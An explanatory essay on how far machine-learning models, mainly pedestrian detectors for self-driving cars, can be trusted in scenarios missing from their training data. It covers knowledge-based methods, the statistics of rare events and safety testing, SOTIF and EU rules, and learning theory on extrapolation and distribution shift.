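# Trusting a data-driven model in scenarios its training data omit, and what knowledge-based methods offer

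## The question, and why scenarios are missing from the data

A data-driven model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from examples rather than hand-written rules. Such models detect pedestrians for cars, forecast the weather and read medical scans, and they tend to do well on cases that resemble their examples. Whether people can rely on them in other cases is an old statistical problem, and it becomes a safety problem when the unusual cases are also dangerous. One proposed remedy is to add existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics or the rules of the road, so that the model doesn't depend on its examples alone.

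*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways of combining learned models with knowledge. It came out of KI Wissen, a project with funding from the German economics ministry that included research institutes and car suppliers such as Bosch, Continental and Valeo. The survey states that it is infeasible to find a public image dataset for training pedestrian detectors that includes a scene where the recording car is about to hit another road user. This is too strong a claim about video in general, since private dashboard cameras do record crashes, but it holds much better for datasets that researchers record on purpose, with instrumented cars and careful drivers. A detector can therefore complete its training without a single example of an imminent collision, when its output matters most.

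### How a model learns, and from what

To build a pedestrian detector, someone first drives a car with cameras through several towns. People then draw a box around every pedestrian in the images. These boxes are the labels, the answers the model should give. The model is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes an image and outputs boxes. A training program compares these boxes with the human ones, computes a score for the disagreement, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the score. After many passes through the images, the two sets of boxes agree closely, and the developers check the model on images held back from training.

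von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, describe the general pattern. There is an unknown mapping from inputs to outputs, the developers choose a set of candidate formulas, and the learning algorithm uses the training data to settle on one of them. They put insufficient data first among the circumstances in which this procedure reaches its limits.

The score is an average over all the examples. If ten images in a million show someone crossing in a wheelchair at night, those ten carry one hundred-thousandth of the weight, so the training program can lower the score almost as far without getting any of them right. If the data contain no such images, the score does not constrain the formula's output for them. The formula still returns an answer, as it does for every image, but that answer is a by-product of fitting the images that are in the data.

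The *training distribution* is the mix of situations from which the training examples came, such as particular towns, weather and hours of the day. The *deployment distribution* is the mix of situations in which the model is used. An *underrepresented scenario* has too few training examples for the model to learn it well, and a *missing scenario* is the extreme case, with none. How many examples are enough depends on the model and on how much the scenario has in common with better-covered ones. For example, a model trained on many cyclists may not need examples of a cyclist in an unusual coat.

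The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a model's error on data like its training data and its error in deployment. (Learning theorists often use the term more narrowly, for the difference between error on the training examples and error on new examples from the same distribution.) Suppose a car's detector misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary weather and half in snow. If one in ten thousand of its training scenes has snow, its overall miss rate on scenes like those is about 1.005%, and nobody looking at the total would suspect a problem with snow. If the car moves to a place where one scene in ten has snow, the miss rate rises to 5.9%. The model is the same, so the gap of nearly five percentage points comes entirely from the larger share of snow scenes.

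A small gap also does not guarantee that the detector works in every condition. With the same invented numbers, if the car had stayed where it was, the gap would have been zero, but the detector would still have missed half the pedestrians on the one snowy day.

Pedestrian detectors lose accuracy when they are tested on images from a different dataset than the one they were trained on. Wörmann and colleagues describe a study by Hasan and others that ran this test across several datasets. General-purpose object detectors trained on larger and more varied sets of images did better than detectors designed for pedestrians. The survey attributes the weakness of the specialised detectors to benchmarks with too little diversity and too few people per image. Pictures from the web and from surveillance cameras probably contain more poses, more kinds of clothing and more partly hidden bodies. The improvement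 came from more varied data, without any added laws of physics or traffic rules, so anyone arguing for knowledge-based methods has to consider this easier alternative wherever such data are available.

### The argument for adding knowledge

A *knowledge-based method* is any technique that adds explicit prior knowledge, such as equations, rules or simulators, to learning from data. Von Rueden and colleagues define knowledge as validated information about how things relate in a given context, which covers both Newton's second law and a physician's experience. *Conformity* is a prediction's agreement with a stated piece of such knowledge. If a model predicts that a lorry at motorway speed will stop within a metre, its prediction does not conform with mechanics.

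With these terms in place, the argument of Wörmann and colleagues comes to four steps:

1. Learned models need representative data, and in real applications they often meet scenarios that their training data represent inadequately.
2. Time, cost and ethics keep developers from simply collecting what is missing, so reliable use in safety-critical applications remains very difficult.
3. Existing knowledge can compensate for deficiencies, errors and ambiguities in the data, and in this way improves generalisation.
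4. Predictions that conform with knowledge are therefore crucial for trustworthy and safe decisions, even in underrepresented scenarios.

Few people who work with these models would dispute the first two steps. For the third, the survey collects many methods from the literature, and some of the work it describes reports gains. In one study of motion planning, Chen and others penalised a learning agent for breaking social norms, such as by passing objects too closely. The agent learned faster, behaved more like a person and beat the comparison algorithm in most cases. Wörmann and colleagues add that such rules narrow the range of solutions the agent can find and take human labour to write. The motion-planning study gives evidence about training speed and social behaviour in the situations the researchers set up, but it does not bear directly on situations that the training left out.

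The fourth step is an assertion, because Wörmann and colleagues surveyed other people's methods and ran no experiment to see whether conforming predictions lead to safer decisions in rare scenarios. They also word their claims more carefully inside the survey than in its abstract. They write that hybrid approaches "have the potential" to improve the handling of rare situations, and argue that including knowledge in a planner will make unfamiliar settings easier to handle. Their introduction lists how to measure the effect of knowledge on a system's behaviour as an open question.

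The word "crucial" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a prediction must conform to deserve trust or, more strongly, that conformity is a good reason to trust it. A safety engineer would like the stronger claim to hold, but a detector can report an empty road when a child is standing in it without violating any law of physics. The weaker claim can fail too. The survey points out that a driver may sometimes have to break a rule of the road to save a life, and then the conforming decision is wrong. We need evidence to judge how far the stronger claim holds, and that evidence depends a good deal on why the scenario was missing.

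### Why scenarios go missing

The most familiar reason scenarios are missing from the data is that they are rare, like a mattress sliding off a van or a horse loose on a motorway. Wörmann and colleagues say that learned systems struggle outside their training domain because many situations occur infrequently. But an event can be almost absent from any one company's recordings and still be common in traffic as a whole. If an event happens once in ten million miles, a developer has to record about ten billion miles to get a thousand examples. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so the same event happens about 300,000 times a year in the United States.

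Collecting and labelling data also cost money. Once a company's cars have cameras, more footage is fairly cheap, but labelling it costs more because someone has to look at every image. In medicine, the labeller may be a radiologist who outlines a tumour slice by slice. A rare scenario can therefore sit on a company's disks for years without becoming a training example, because no one has found and labelled it.

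Other scenes are missing because staging them would hurt people. No research team will send a child running in front of a moving car to record the scene, and no hospital will withhold treatment from a patient to document the decline. Tests with foam dummies on rails can partly replace the missing road scenes, but the dummies move and reflect light only somewhat like children, and a model trained on the recordings learns how dummies look and move.

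Consent and privacy remove scenes that did happen and that someone did record. A hospital may hold thousands of scans of an unusual disease which it may not pass on to a developer. A street camera may have filmed the very collision that the driving datasets lack, along with the face of the person who died in it. Asking permission recovers a part of this material, but the people who agree can differ from those who refuse, and the resulting dataset then leans towards the first group. (Clinical trials have a similar problem with the patients they leave out.)

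Other conditions are missing because they have not occurred yet, such as a heatwave hotter than any on record, a type of vehicle that no manufacturer has built, or a road sign that a government will introduce in three years. In its vocabulary for driving systems, ISO (2022), the international standards organisation, gives a similar example of an uncommon sign that the designers never included in the specification, so the system cannot process it properly.

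A developer can reduce the first two causes by spending money on more cars, more miles, more annotators and searches through old footage. The study of pedestrian detectors suggests that the return can be good, but examples get steadily more expensive as the scenario gets rarer. Staging dangerous scenes with real people is unethical at any budget. Money helps only partly with consent, since a developer can pay willing participants and invest in ways of removing faces and names, but must still respect a refusal. Neither a larger budget nor a more permissive ethics board would help a developer collect data on events that haven't happened yet.

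A knowledge-based method has to be better or cheaper than buying more data, unless ethics or time rules out collecting that data. In those cases, Wörmann and colleagues recommend simulation, in which a developer generates images of near-collisions on a computer and mixes them with real ones. The generated images are based on what the simulator's programmers knew or assumed about tyres, light and the way startled people move, not on new observations, so errors in those assumptions enter the training set too. The simulator is hard to check because checking it would require real scenes that nobody may stage.

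### The arithmetic of rarity

Rare failures cause trouble a second time when someone tries to find out whether a finished system is safe. Suppose each trial of a system fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. How large could *p* be before a clean record of *n* trials became surprising, if "surprising" means a chance below 5%? Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and so

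*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the approximation is good once *n* exceeds about 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be one in a thousand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical evidence, therefore advises against ever reading "zero events detected" as proof that a treatment does not cause the effect. But an upper bound is a poor estimate of the rate itself. The drug-safety paper notes that a side effect nobody saw in the trials can end up with a higher listed frequency than it really has.

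The same calculation applies to a dataset. If a million independent scenes include no example of a scenario, its frequency may still be as high as three in a million, and a fleet that encounters a billion scenes could meet it 3,000 times. Successive video frames are far from independent, so the upper limit for a recording is much higher than one calculated from its frame count.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applies this reasoning to road deaths. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers, treating each mile as a trial. If *R* is the probability of completing a mile without a failure and *C* is the confidence level, the number of failure-free miles needed is *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*). The rule of three approximates this formula at 95% confidence. American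 traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

The death rate has changed since then. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a release from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives a rate of 1.19 for 2024 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. This half-year figure is not quite comparable with the full-year ones, because the rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, lower than the rate for the whole year. Putting these rates into the same formula, with the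 same hundred cars, gives the following.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed (95%) | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 |
| 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million | 11.5 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 272 million | 12.4 |
| First half of 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | 294 million | 13.4 |

For the latest full year, the required mileage is therefore almost the same as in the original calculation. It rises as human drivers get safer, because the cars then have to meet a stricter benchmark. The choice of confidence level affects it more than ten years of change in the death rate. At the 2013 rate, about 64 million miles would be enough for 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, and about 420 million would be needed for 99%.

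These figures are lower limits, since they assume a test without any deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years of driving for the hundred cars. Lower death rates take even more miles to estimate. More common harms are much easier to bound. Reported injuries ran at 77 per 100 million miles in 2013, and a little under four million miles without one would be enough to bound the cars' injury rate at that level. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate up to about two hundred times that of human drivers.

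The figure of a hundred cars is easy to criticize. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one message proposes 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, 250 days a year. They would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and 275 million miles in a little over five months. The arithmetic is right, and driverless fleets have now recorded far more miles than anyone had in 2016. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads would already be deployment, and the people around them would bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

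More fundamentally, the formula assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini defends the RAND conclusion and states this premise, counting the roads and the pattern of driving as part of use. The premise fails when a software update changes the system, or when expansion to a new city changes the deployment distribution. For example, 275 million miles driven in dry suburbs give an upper bound on the death rate only for dry suburbs.

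The bound also weakens quickly when applied to a single scenario. The rule of three still holds, but *n* is now the number of trials in that scenario. Suppose one mile in ten thousand has a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. A clean run of 275 million miles then contains 27,500 such encounters, and the 95% ceiling on fatal failures per encounter is about one in 9,200, which is respectable. But for a scenario that comes up thirty times in the entire run, the ceiling is one in ten. For one that never comes up, *n* is zero and the record sets no limit, however many miles the cars have driven.

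### How standards and law treat the gap

The car industry has a standard, ISO 21448, for systems that are dangerous without being broken. The older ISO 26262 series covers faults, such as a failed sensor or a crashed program. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. ISO gives the example of an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign on the motorway for a vehicle ahead and stops the car, even though every part is working. According to ISO 21448, such weaknesses are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning.

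Engineers who follow the standard classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. A hazardous scenario is one that causes hazardous behaviour in the system. The standard's 2019 forerunner used the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) uses it to explain how scenarios are meant to move between the four categories. Hazard identification turns unknown unsafe scenarios into known unsafe ones, and mitigation then turns these into known safe ones. Under the standard's 2022 version, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) summarises it, developers have to evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

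The unknown hazardous area overlaps with the scenarios missing from the training data, but the two are not the same. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs from outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown hazardous area. But a missing scenario can also be a known one. Every engineer knows that a child may run out from behind a bus, though the training set may have no example of it. An unknown hazard may also be present in the training set, as footage of something that the detector handles badly without anyone having noticed. The distinction affects what knowledge can do. A specific rule about buses and children helps only with a scenario that somebody has thought of. A general law, such as the one relating speed to braking distance, holds even in scenarios that nobody has imagined, but it gives much less guidance on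 what to do in them.

The standard is less definite about quantities. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reviews the literature on computer-generated test scenarios and points out that the standard contains no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. The standard suggests sixteen methods for evaluating the remaining risk and lets the developer choose among them. Its definitions include "one accident per X km", derived from traffic statistics, as a possible criterion of acceptable risk, and an endurance run of Y hours without hazardous behaviour as a possible test target, but give no values for X or Y. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of at most one accident per X kilometres with 95% confidence requires about 3X kilometres without an accident. If X comes from fatal accidents, this is the RAND calculation again. Perhaps for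 this reason, the manufacturer also has to set up a process for monitoring the system in the field after release, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes, so that ordinary use supplies some of the evidence that testing could not.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and as far as possible free of errors and complete. Providers must also take account of the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use the system. These requirements affect cars only indirectly, because the EU approves vehicles under separate regulations, whose drafters must take the Act's requirements into account. The requirements do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since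 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists by name, and the later one is for AI inside products that other EU safety law already covers.

Even a statistically representative dataset would contain too few examples of a rare scenario for a model to learn it. If a situation makes up one in a million of the scenes that a model will encounter, a perfectly representative dataset of a million scenes holds about one example of it. A developer who wants the model to learn that situation has to collect many more examples than a representative sample would contain, which makes the dataset less representative of real driving. Article 10 leaves room for this, since it ties "sufficiently" to the purpose of the system, but it does not specify how many examples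 any scenario needs. For scenes that nobody is allowed to stage, there may be no examples to collect.

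## What learning theory says about cases outside the training data

A pedestrian detector trained without any snow still returns boxes for a snowy street. Whether anyone has grounds to believe those boxes is a version of the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume set out in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Problem of Induction* explains that Hume considered two kinds of argument for inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones. Logic alone cannot justify the inference, because the next case could differ from all earlier ones without contradiction. Arguing from experience that such inferences will keep working because they have worked so far is circular, since it relies on the same kind of inference.

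In the 1950s Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty. Suppose a stone is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald on record is both green and grue, so the records fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first statement implies that emeralds dug up after 2030 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. So even if past patterns were guaranteed to continue, we would still have to know which pattern.

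*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives a numerical example of this. It compares the sine function with its Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers of *x* that approximates the sine near zero. Between −π and π, the ninth-degree polynomial differs from the sine by at most 0.007, which a little measurement noise would hide, so noisy training data from this range can't establish which function produced them. At 2π, however, the sine is back at zero, while the polynomial has reached about 11.9. If the developers give the network the sine and cosine of *x* as inputs instead of *x*, it continues the wave correctly, because every new *x* corresponds to a point on a circle that the training data already cover. Its training error is no better than before. This choice of inputs assumes that the process repeats, and the predictions would be badly wrong if the data had come from the polynomial.

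The philosopher John Norton responds to Hume by denying that induction has universal rules. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that facts about its subject justify an inference. One careful measurement of the melting point of pure bismuth holds for all bismuth, because pure samples of an element share a structure. A measurement on one candle doesn't settle the melting point of wax, since "wax" covers many different mixtures. On this view, how much we can infer about wet roads from dry-road recordings depends on facts about tyres and water.

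Norton concedes that "something like a regress" follows, since we know the facts that license an induction through further inductions. This need not trouble engineers as much as it troubles philosophers, because those facts, such as how rubber grips wet asphalt, often have far more evidence behind them than the prediction that relies on them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Computer scientists met the same problem in the 1990s, when David Wolpert proved the first of the "no-free-lunch" theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six of the kinds, and a learning algorithm has to predict whether the other two are tasty. The two missing labels can turn out in four ways. Whatever the algorithm predicts,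 it gets both labels right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in one. Every algorithm therefore has an average error of one half, the same as a coin toss, even if it always bets against the pattern in the bowls already tasted.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Developers commonly use cross-validation, choosing the model that does best on held-back data. If Wolpert is right, this is no more justified than choosing the one that does worst. Equivalence on average also matters for safety because, as the Santa Fe Institute describes Wolpert's theorems, one algorithm can be slightly better than another in most circumstances only by being far worse in the rest.

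Critics objected to the averaging. Counting the four outcomes equally assumes that the six tasted bowls carry no information about the other two. Learning is impossible by definition in such a world, so it is no surprise that every algorithm does equally badly there. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers a different weighting must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weighting is also an assumption, and that Wolpert has not justified it either. They keep a weaker claim, that any algorithm whose only input is data will fail in some situation where another algorithm succeeds.

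Most standard methods need more than data. The developer also supplies a set of candidate formulas, or a prior probability for each, and this choice contains the assumptions. The method is then justified relative to that choice, with a guarantee of roughly the form "if a good formula is among the candidates, this procedure will find one nearly as good". The choice itself has no absolute justification, as Sterkenburg argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023).

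Sterkenburg and Grünwald also draw on an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every induction needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. This helps when assessing a particular system, because a narrow assumption about tyres is much easier to investigate than one about the universe. But the relative guarantees usually also require the test cases to be drawn from the training distribution, and a scenario missing from the training data does not meet that condition.

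### Splitting the error

Some arithmetic is possible even without an assumption about the missing cases. Sort the scenes a model may meet into types, such as "cyclist, rain, dusk". Let *m* be the share of deployment scenes whose type never occurs in the training data. Then

error = (1 − *m*) × *e*_seen + *m* × *e*_unseen,

where *e*_seen and *e*_unseen are the error rates on the two groups. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use this split for accuracy, with a threshold that lets them count thinly covered types as unseen too.

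Statisticians have had an estimate of the unseen share *m* since 1953, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) introduces it with an urn of coloured balls. After *n* draws, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next ball has a new colour is the number of colours seen exactly once, divided by *n*. To see why this works, suppose we set aside one of the *n* drawn balls at random. Its colour is missing from the remaining *n* − 1 balls exactly when that colour was drawn only once. The fraction of such balls is therefore an unbiased estimate of the unseen share after *n* − 1 draws, and one more draw hardly changes that share.

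Suppose a dataset has 10,000 scenes, and 120 types occur in it exactly once. Then *m* is about 120/10,000, or 1.2%. If the detector errs on 0.5% of scenes of the seen types, these contribute 0.988 × 0.5%, or about 0.49%, to the total error. The unseen types add between 0 and 1.2%, so the total is between about 0.5% and 1.7%. An insurer with a large fleet could perhaps accept this range, but the risk to a pedestrian in one of the unseen scenes depends on *e*_unseen, the error rate on the unseen types, which could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

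The 1.2% estimate has its own margin of error. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), quote a general bound under which the true share exceeds its expected value by ε or more with a probability of at most e^(−ε²*n*). For 10,000 scenes and a probability of 5%, ε is 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The bound describes the worst case over all possible distributions, and typical errors are much smaller. Lee and Böhme used a search algorithm to find better estimators, whose mean squared error is about 80% of Good–Turing's. But no estimator can be accurate in relative terms for every distribution, however large the sample, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014).

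The choice of types affects the answer far more. If every image counts as its own type, all 10,000 scenes are unique and *m* is 100%, whereas *m* is zero if the only types are day and night. Pal and colleagues show the effect in a public dataset of recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting by activity gave 14 states, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The thinly covered share grew each time. They divided a second dataset even more finely and found about 95% of it in states with fewer than five examples. The figure was also about 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They take the match as a sign of a general property of deployed systems, but it seems more likely to reflect how finely they divided the two datasets, since merging some categories would have lowered either figure.

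The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that the scenes are independent draws from the deployment distribution. If the cars move to a mountain town, the 1.2% is still an estimate for the towns they came from.

Pal and colleagues suggest that physical knowledge can reduce the share of cases missing from the training data. If a program rescales every stride to a standard pace, slow and fast walking become one state, and examples of either count for both. This could help in a scenario with few examples, but only if the merged states are alike in the ways that affect the prediction. Pal and colleagues report no experiment testing whether accuracy improves in such scenarios.

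### Reweighting the examples

Developers who expect more snow in deployment than in training can make the snow scenes count for more. The standard method is importance weighting, which *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) still describes as "principled and widely adopted". It multiplies the error on each training example *x* by

*w*(*x*) = *p*_deploy(*x*) / *p*_train(*x*),

the frequency of such scenes in deployment divided by their frequency in training. The weighted average over training scenes then has the same expected value as a plain average over deployment scenes, as long as the right answer for a given scene is the same in both.

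In the earlier snow example, one training scene in ten thousand had snow, compared with one deployment scene in ten. A snow scene therefore gets a weight of 1,000, and any other scene about 0.9. In a set of 10,000 scenes, the single snowy image would account for a tenth of the total score, and anything odd about it would be weighted just as heavily. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns of this sensitivity to a few examples, or even one. A common rule of thumb divides the number of examples by the average squared weight, here about 101, so these 10,000 scenes are equivalent to about 100 equally weighted ones.

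For a missing scenario, *p*_train is zero, so the ratio is undefined and there is no example to multiply by it. A program that computes the weighted average will not report an error, but the figure it returns will leave out the missing scenarios. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* states the mathematical condition that *p*_train must be above zero wherever *p*_deploy is. The *support* of the training distribution (the set of situations it can produce) must therefore include the support of the deployment distribution. *Mandoline* (2021), which presents a method for evaluating models under such shifts, treats a change of support as one of the two main obstacles to weighting.

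Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, extend importance weighting to deployments that go beyond the training support. They use weighting for situations inside the support and train directly on labelled examples from deployment for those outside it. This is sensible, but it requires examples of the missing scenario.

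### A bound on the error in deployment

The best-known general result about training in one setting and working in another comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their model *h* sorts inputs into two classes, and developers choose it from a class *H* of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every *h* in the class satisfies

error_deploy(*h*) ≤ error_train(*h*) + ½*d* + 4√((2*v* ln(2*n*) + ln(2/δ)) / *n*) + λ.

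- error_train(*h*) is the model's error on the training distribution. Developers can estimate it from labelled images that they held back.
- *d* measures how different the two sets of inputs are in the eyes of the candidates. Take two candidates and note how often they disagree on training inputs and on deployment inputs. Find the pair for which these two rates differ most, and double the difference. This takes images from both settings but no labels.
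- The square root allows for estimating *d* from only *n* images per setting. Here *v* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible combination.
- λ is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single candidate achieves.

Nobody can estimate λ without labels from deployment. Ben-David and colleagues assume that it is small, because adaptation is hopeless otherwise. Suppose a traffic officer's raised palm means "stop" where the training images come from and "go" where the car will drive. The images in the two places look the same, so *d* is near zero. A model trained in the first place has a training error near zero but is wrong nearly every time in the second. Here λ is 1, and nobody could discover this from the unlabelled images.

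The square-root term also limits the bound's practical use. With *v* = 10, a million images and δ = 5%, it adds about 0.07 to the bound on the error rate. With *v* at one million, which is not large for a modern network, it adds more than 20. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound then rules out no possible error rate.

If the missing scenario is treated as the whole deployment setting, and *H* contains two candidates that agree on every training scene but disagree on every scene of the missing kind, then ½*d* equals 1 and the bound places no limit on the error. The candidates in a large network's class are so varied that such pairs almost certainly exist, though it is less clear that ordinary training would ever produce them.

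### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that training procedures are often *underspecified*, meaning that they can return many models that do equally well on held-back data. In their simplest example, the standard equations for an epidemic have two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts can determine that difference but not β and *D* separately.

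For instance, the growth rate is 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and with β = 0.6 and *D* = 2.5. But the equations predict that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 6% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the same early data and obtained forecasts with peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of *D* at which the fitting program started.

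The data came from these same equations, so every forecast fit the correct theory exactly. The theory ruled out some candidates but still allowed a wide range of possible answers. Modellers who advise governments narrow that range with additional knowledge, such as measurements of virus in patients, which help estimate *D*, and surveys of how often people meet, which help estimate β.

The same thing happens in problems without known equations. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters. On ordinary test images, the copies scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images poorly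 predicted its score on pixelated ones. A larger classifier with far more training data scored much higher on pixelated images, at 55.5%, but its copies also varied more on them than on ordinary images.

They ran a similar test on a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the model varied more in accuracy on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, but chance alone would produce a difference in spread this large less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

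A clinic with one of these copies could not have determined from the standard test score which kind it had. Disagreement between copies can sometimes indicate that an input is unfamiliar, but agreement is weaker evidence because copies from the same procedure can share a mistake.

### What networks do away from their data

Since the data leave the choice open, a model's output far from them depends on how its designers built and trained it. *Extrapolation* means predicting a stronger or more distant case from weaker or nearer ones, and we know a good deal about how it goes wrong in one common kind of network, which is built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). As an input moves steadily away from the data in one direction, each unit eventually stays on or stays off.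 Once every unit has settled, the network's output follows a straight line.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a network's output quickly approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the training data in a given direction. At distance *t*, the slope differs from its final value by at most a constant times 1/*t*. The proof covers an idealised two-layer network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitesimally small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the output became almost exactly straight as soon as the input left the training range. These networks could not continue a quadratic, a cosine or a square root beyond that range. They would fail in the same way on braking distance, which grows with the square of speed.

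When the true function was linear, the networks extrapolated it well as long as the training data spread out from the origin in every direction. If one input never varied in training, or always had the same sign, their errors outside the training data were much larger. Xu and colleagues connect this with image collections in which camels appear only in deserts. Such collections lack a whole direction of variation because they have no camels against other backgrounds.

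"How Neural Networks Extrapolate" also gives what may be the best theoretical argument for adding knowledge to a model. Its example is a graph neural network, which passes numbers between the nodes of a network such as a road map, trained to find shortest routes. To find the shortest distance to a town, the model must add the distance to each neighbouring town and the length of the connecting road, then take the smallest sum. If the designers build in the second step, the model only has to learn the addition. Addition is linear, so ReLU units can continue it beyond the training data. With suitable built-in structure and training data, the networks predicted well on graphs whose sizes, shapes and road lengths were absent from training.

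The built-in minimum may make no difference within the training range, because an ordinary network can approximate it there, so a test on held-back data would not show its value. It is also easy to choose the wrong structure. A network with two layers of quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic function correctly, but one with four layers failed because stacking the units produces higher powers. Xu and colleagues say that finding the right structure takes either knowledge of the subject or an extensive search.

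### When generalisation beyond the data is provable

Several papers from 2026 prove that a model can generalise to unfamiliar cases under stated conditions. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) assumes that the correct output depends on only a few of the input's many features. If a model also uses few features and fits all the training examples, then, given enough examples, it will be accurate on any new distribution that overlaps sufficiently with the old one on the relevant features. These are the features the model uses together with those that determine the correct output, and the others can change freely. For example, if shape alone determines whether something is a pedestrian, and the model uses only shape, new backgrounds do no harm. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the total number of features, so going from a thousand features to a million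 only doubles that part of the requirement. However, a developer who isn't sure which features determine the correct output can't check the overlap.

Many missing scenarios are new combinations of familiar elements, such as snow at night when the data contain snowy days and clear nights. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies such data, in which examples vary along one factor at a time. Its method assumes that random noise enters before the unknown function acts. Outputs at the edge of the data then contain some information about inputs slightly beyond it. If the noise enters afterwards, as measurement error does, the outputs lack that information.

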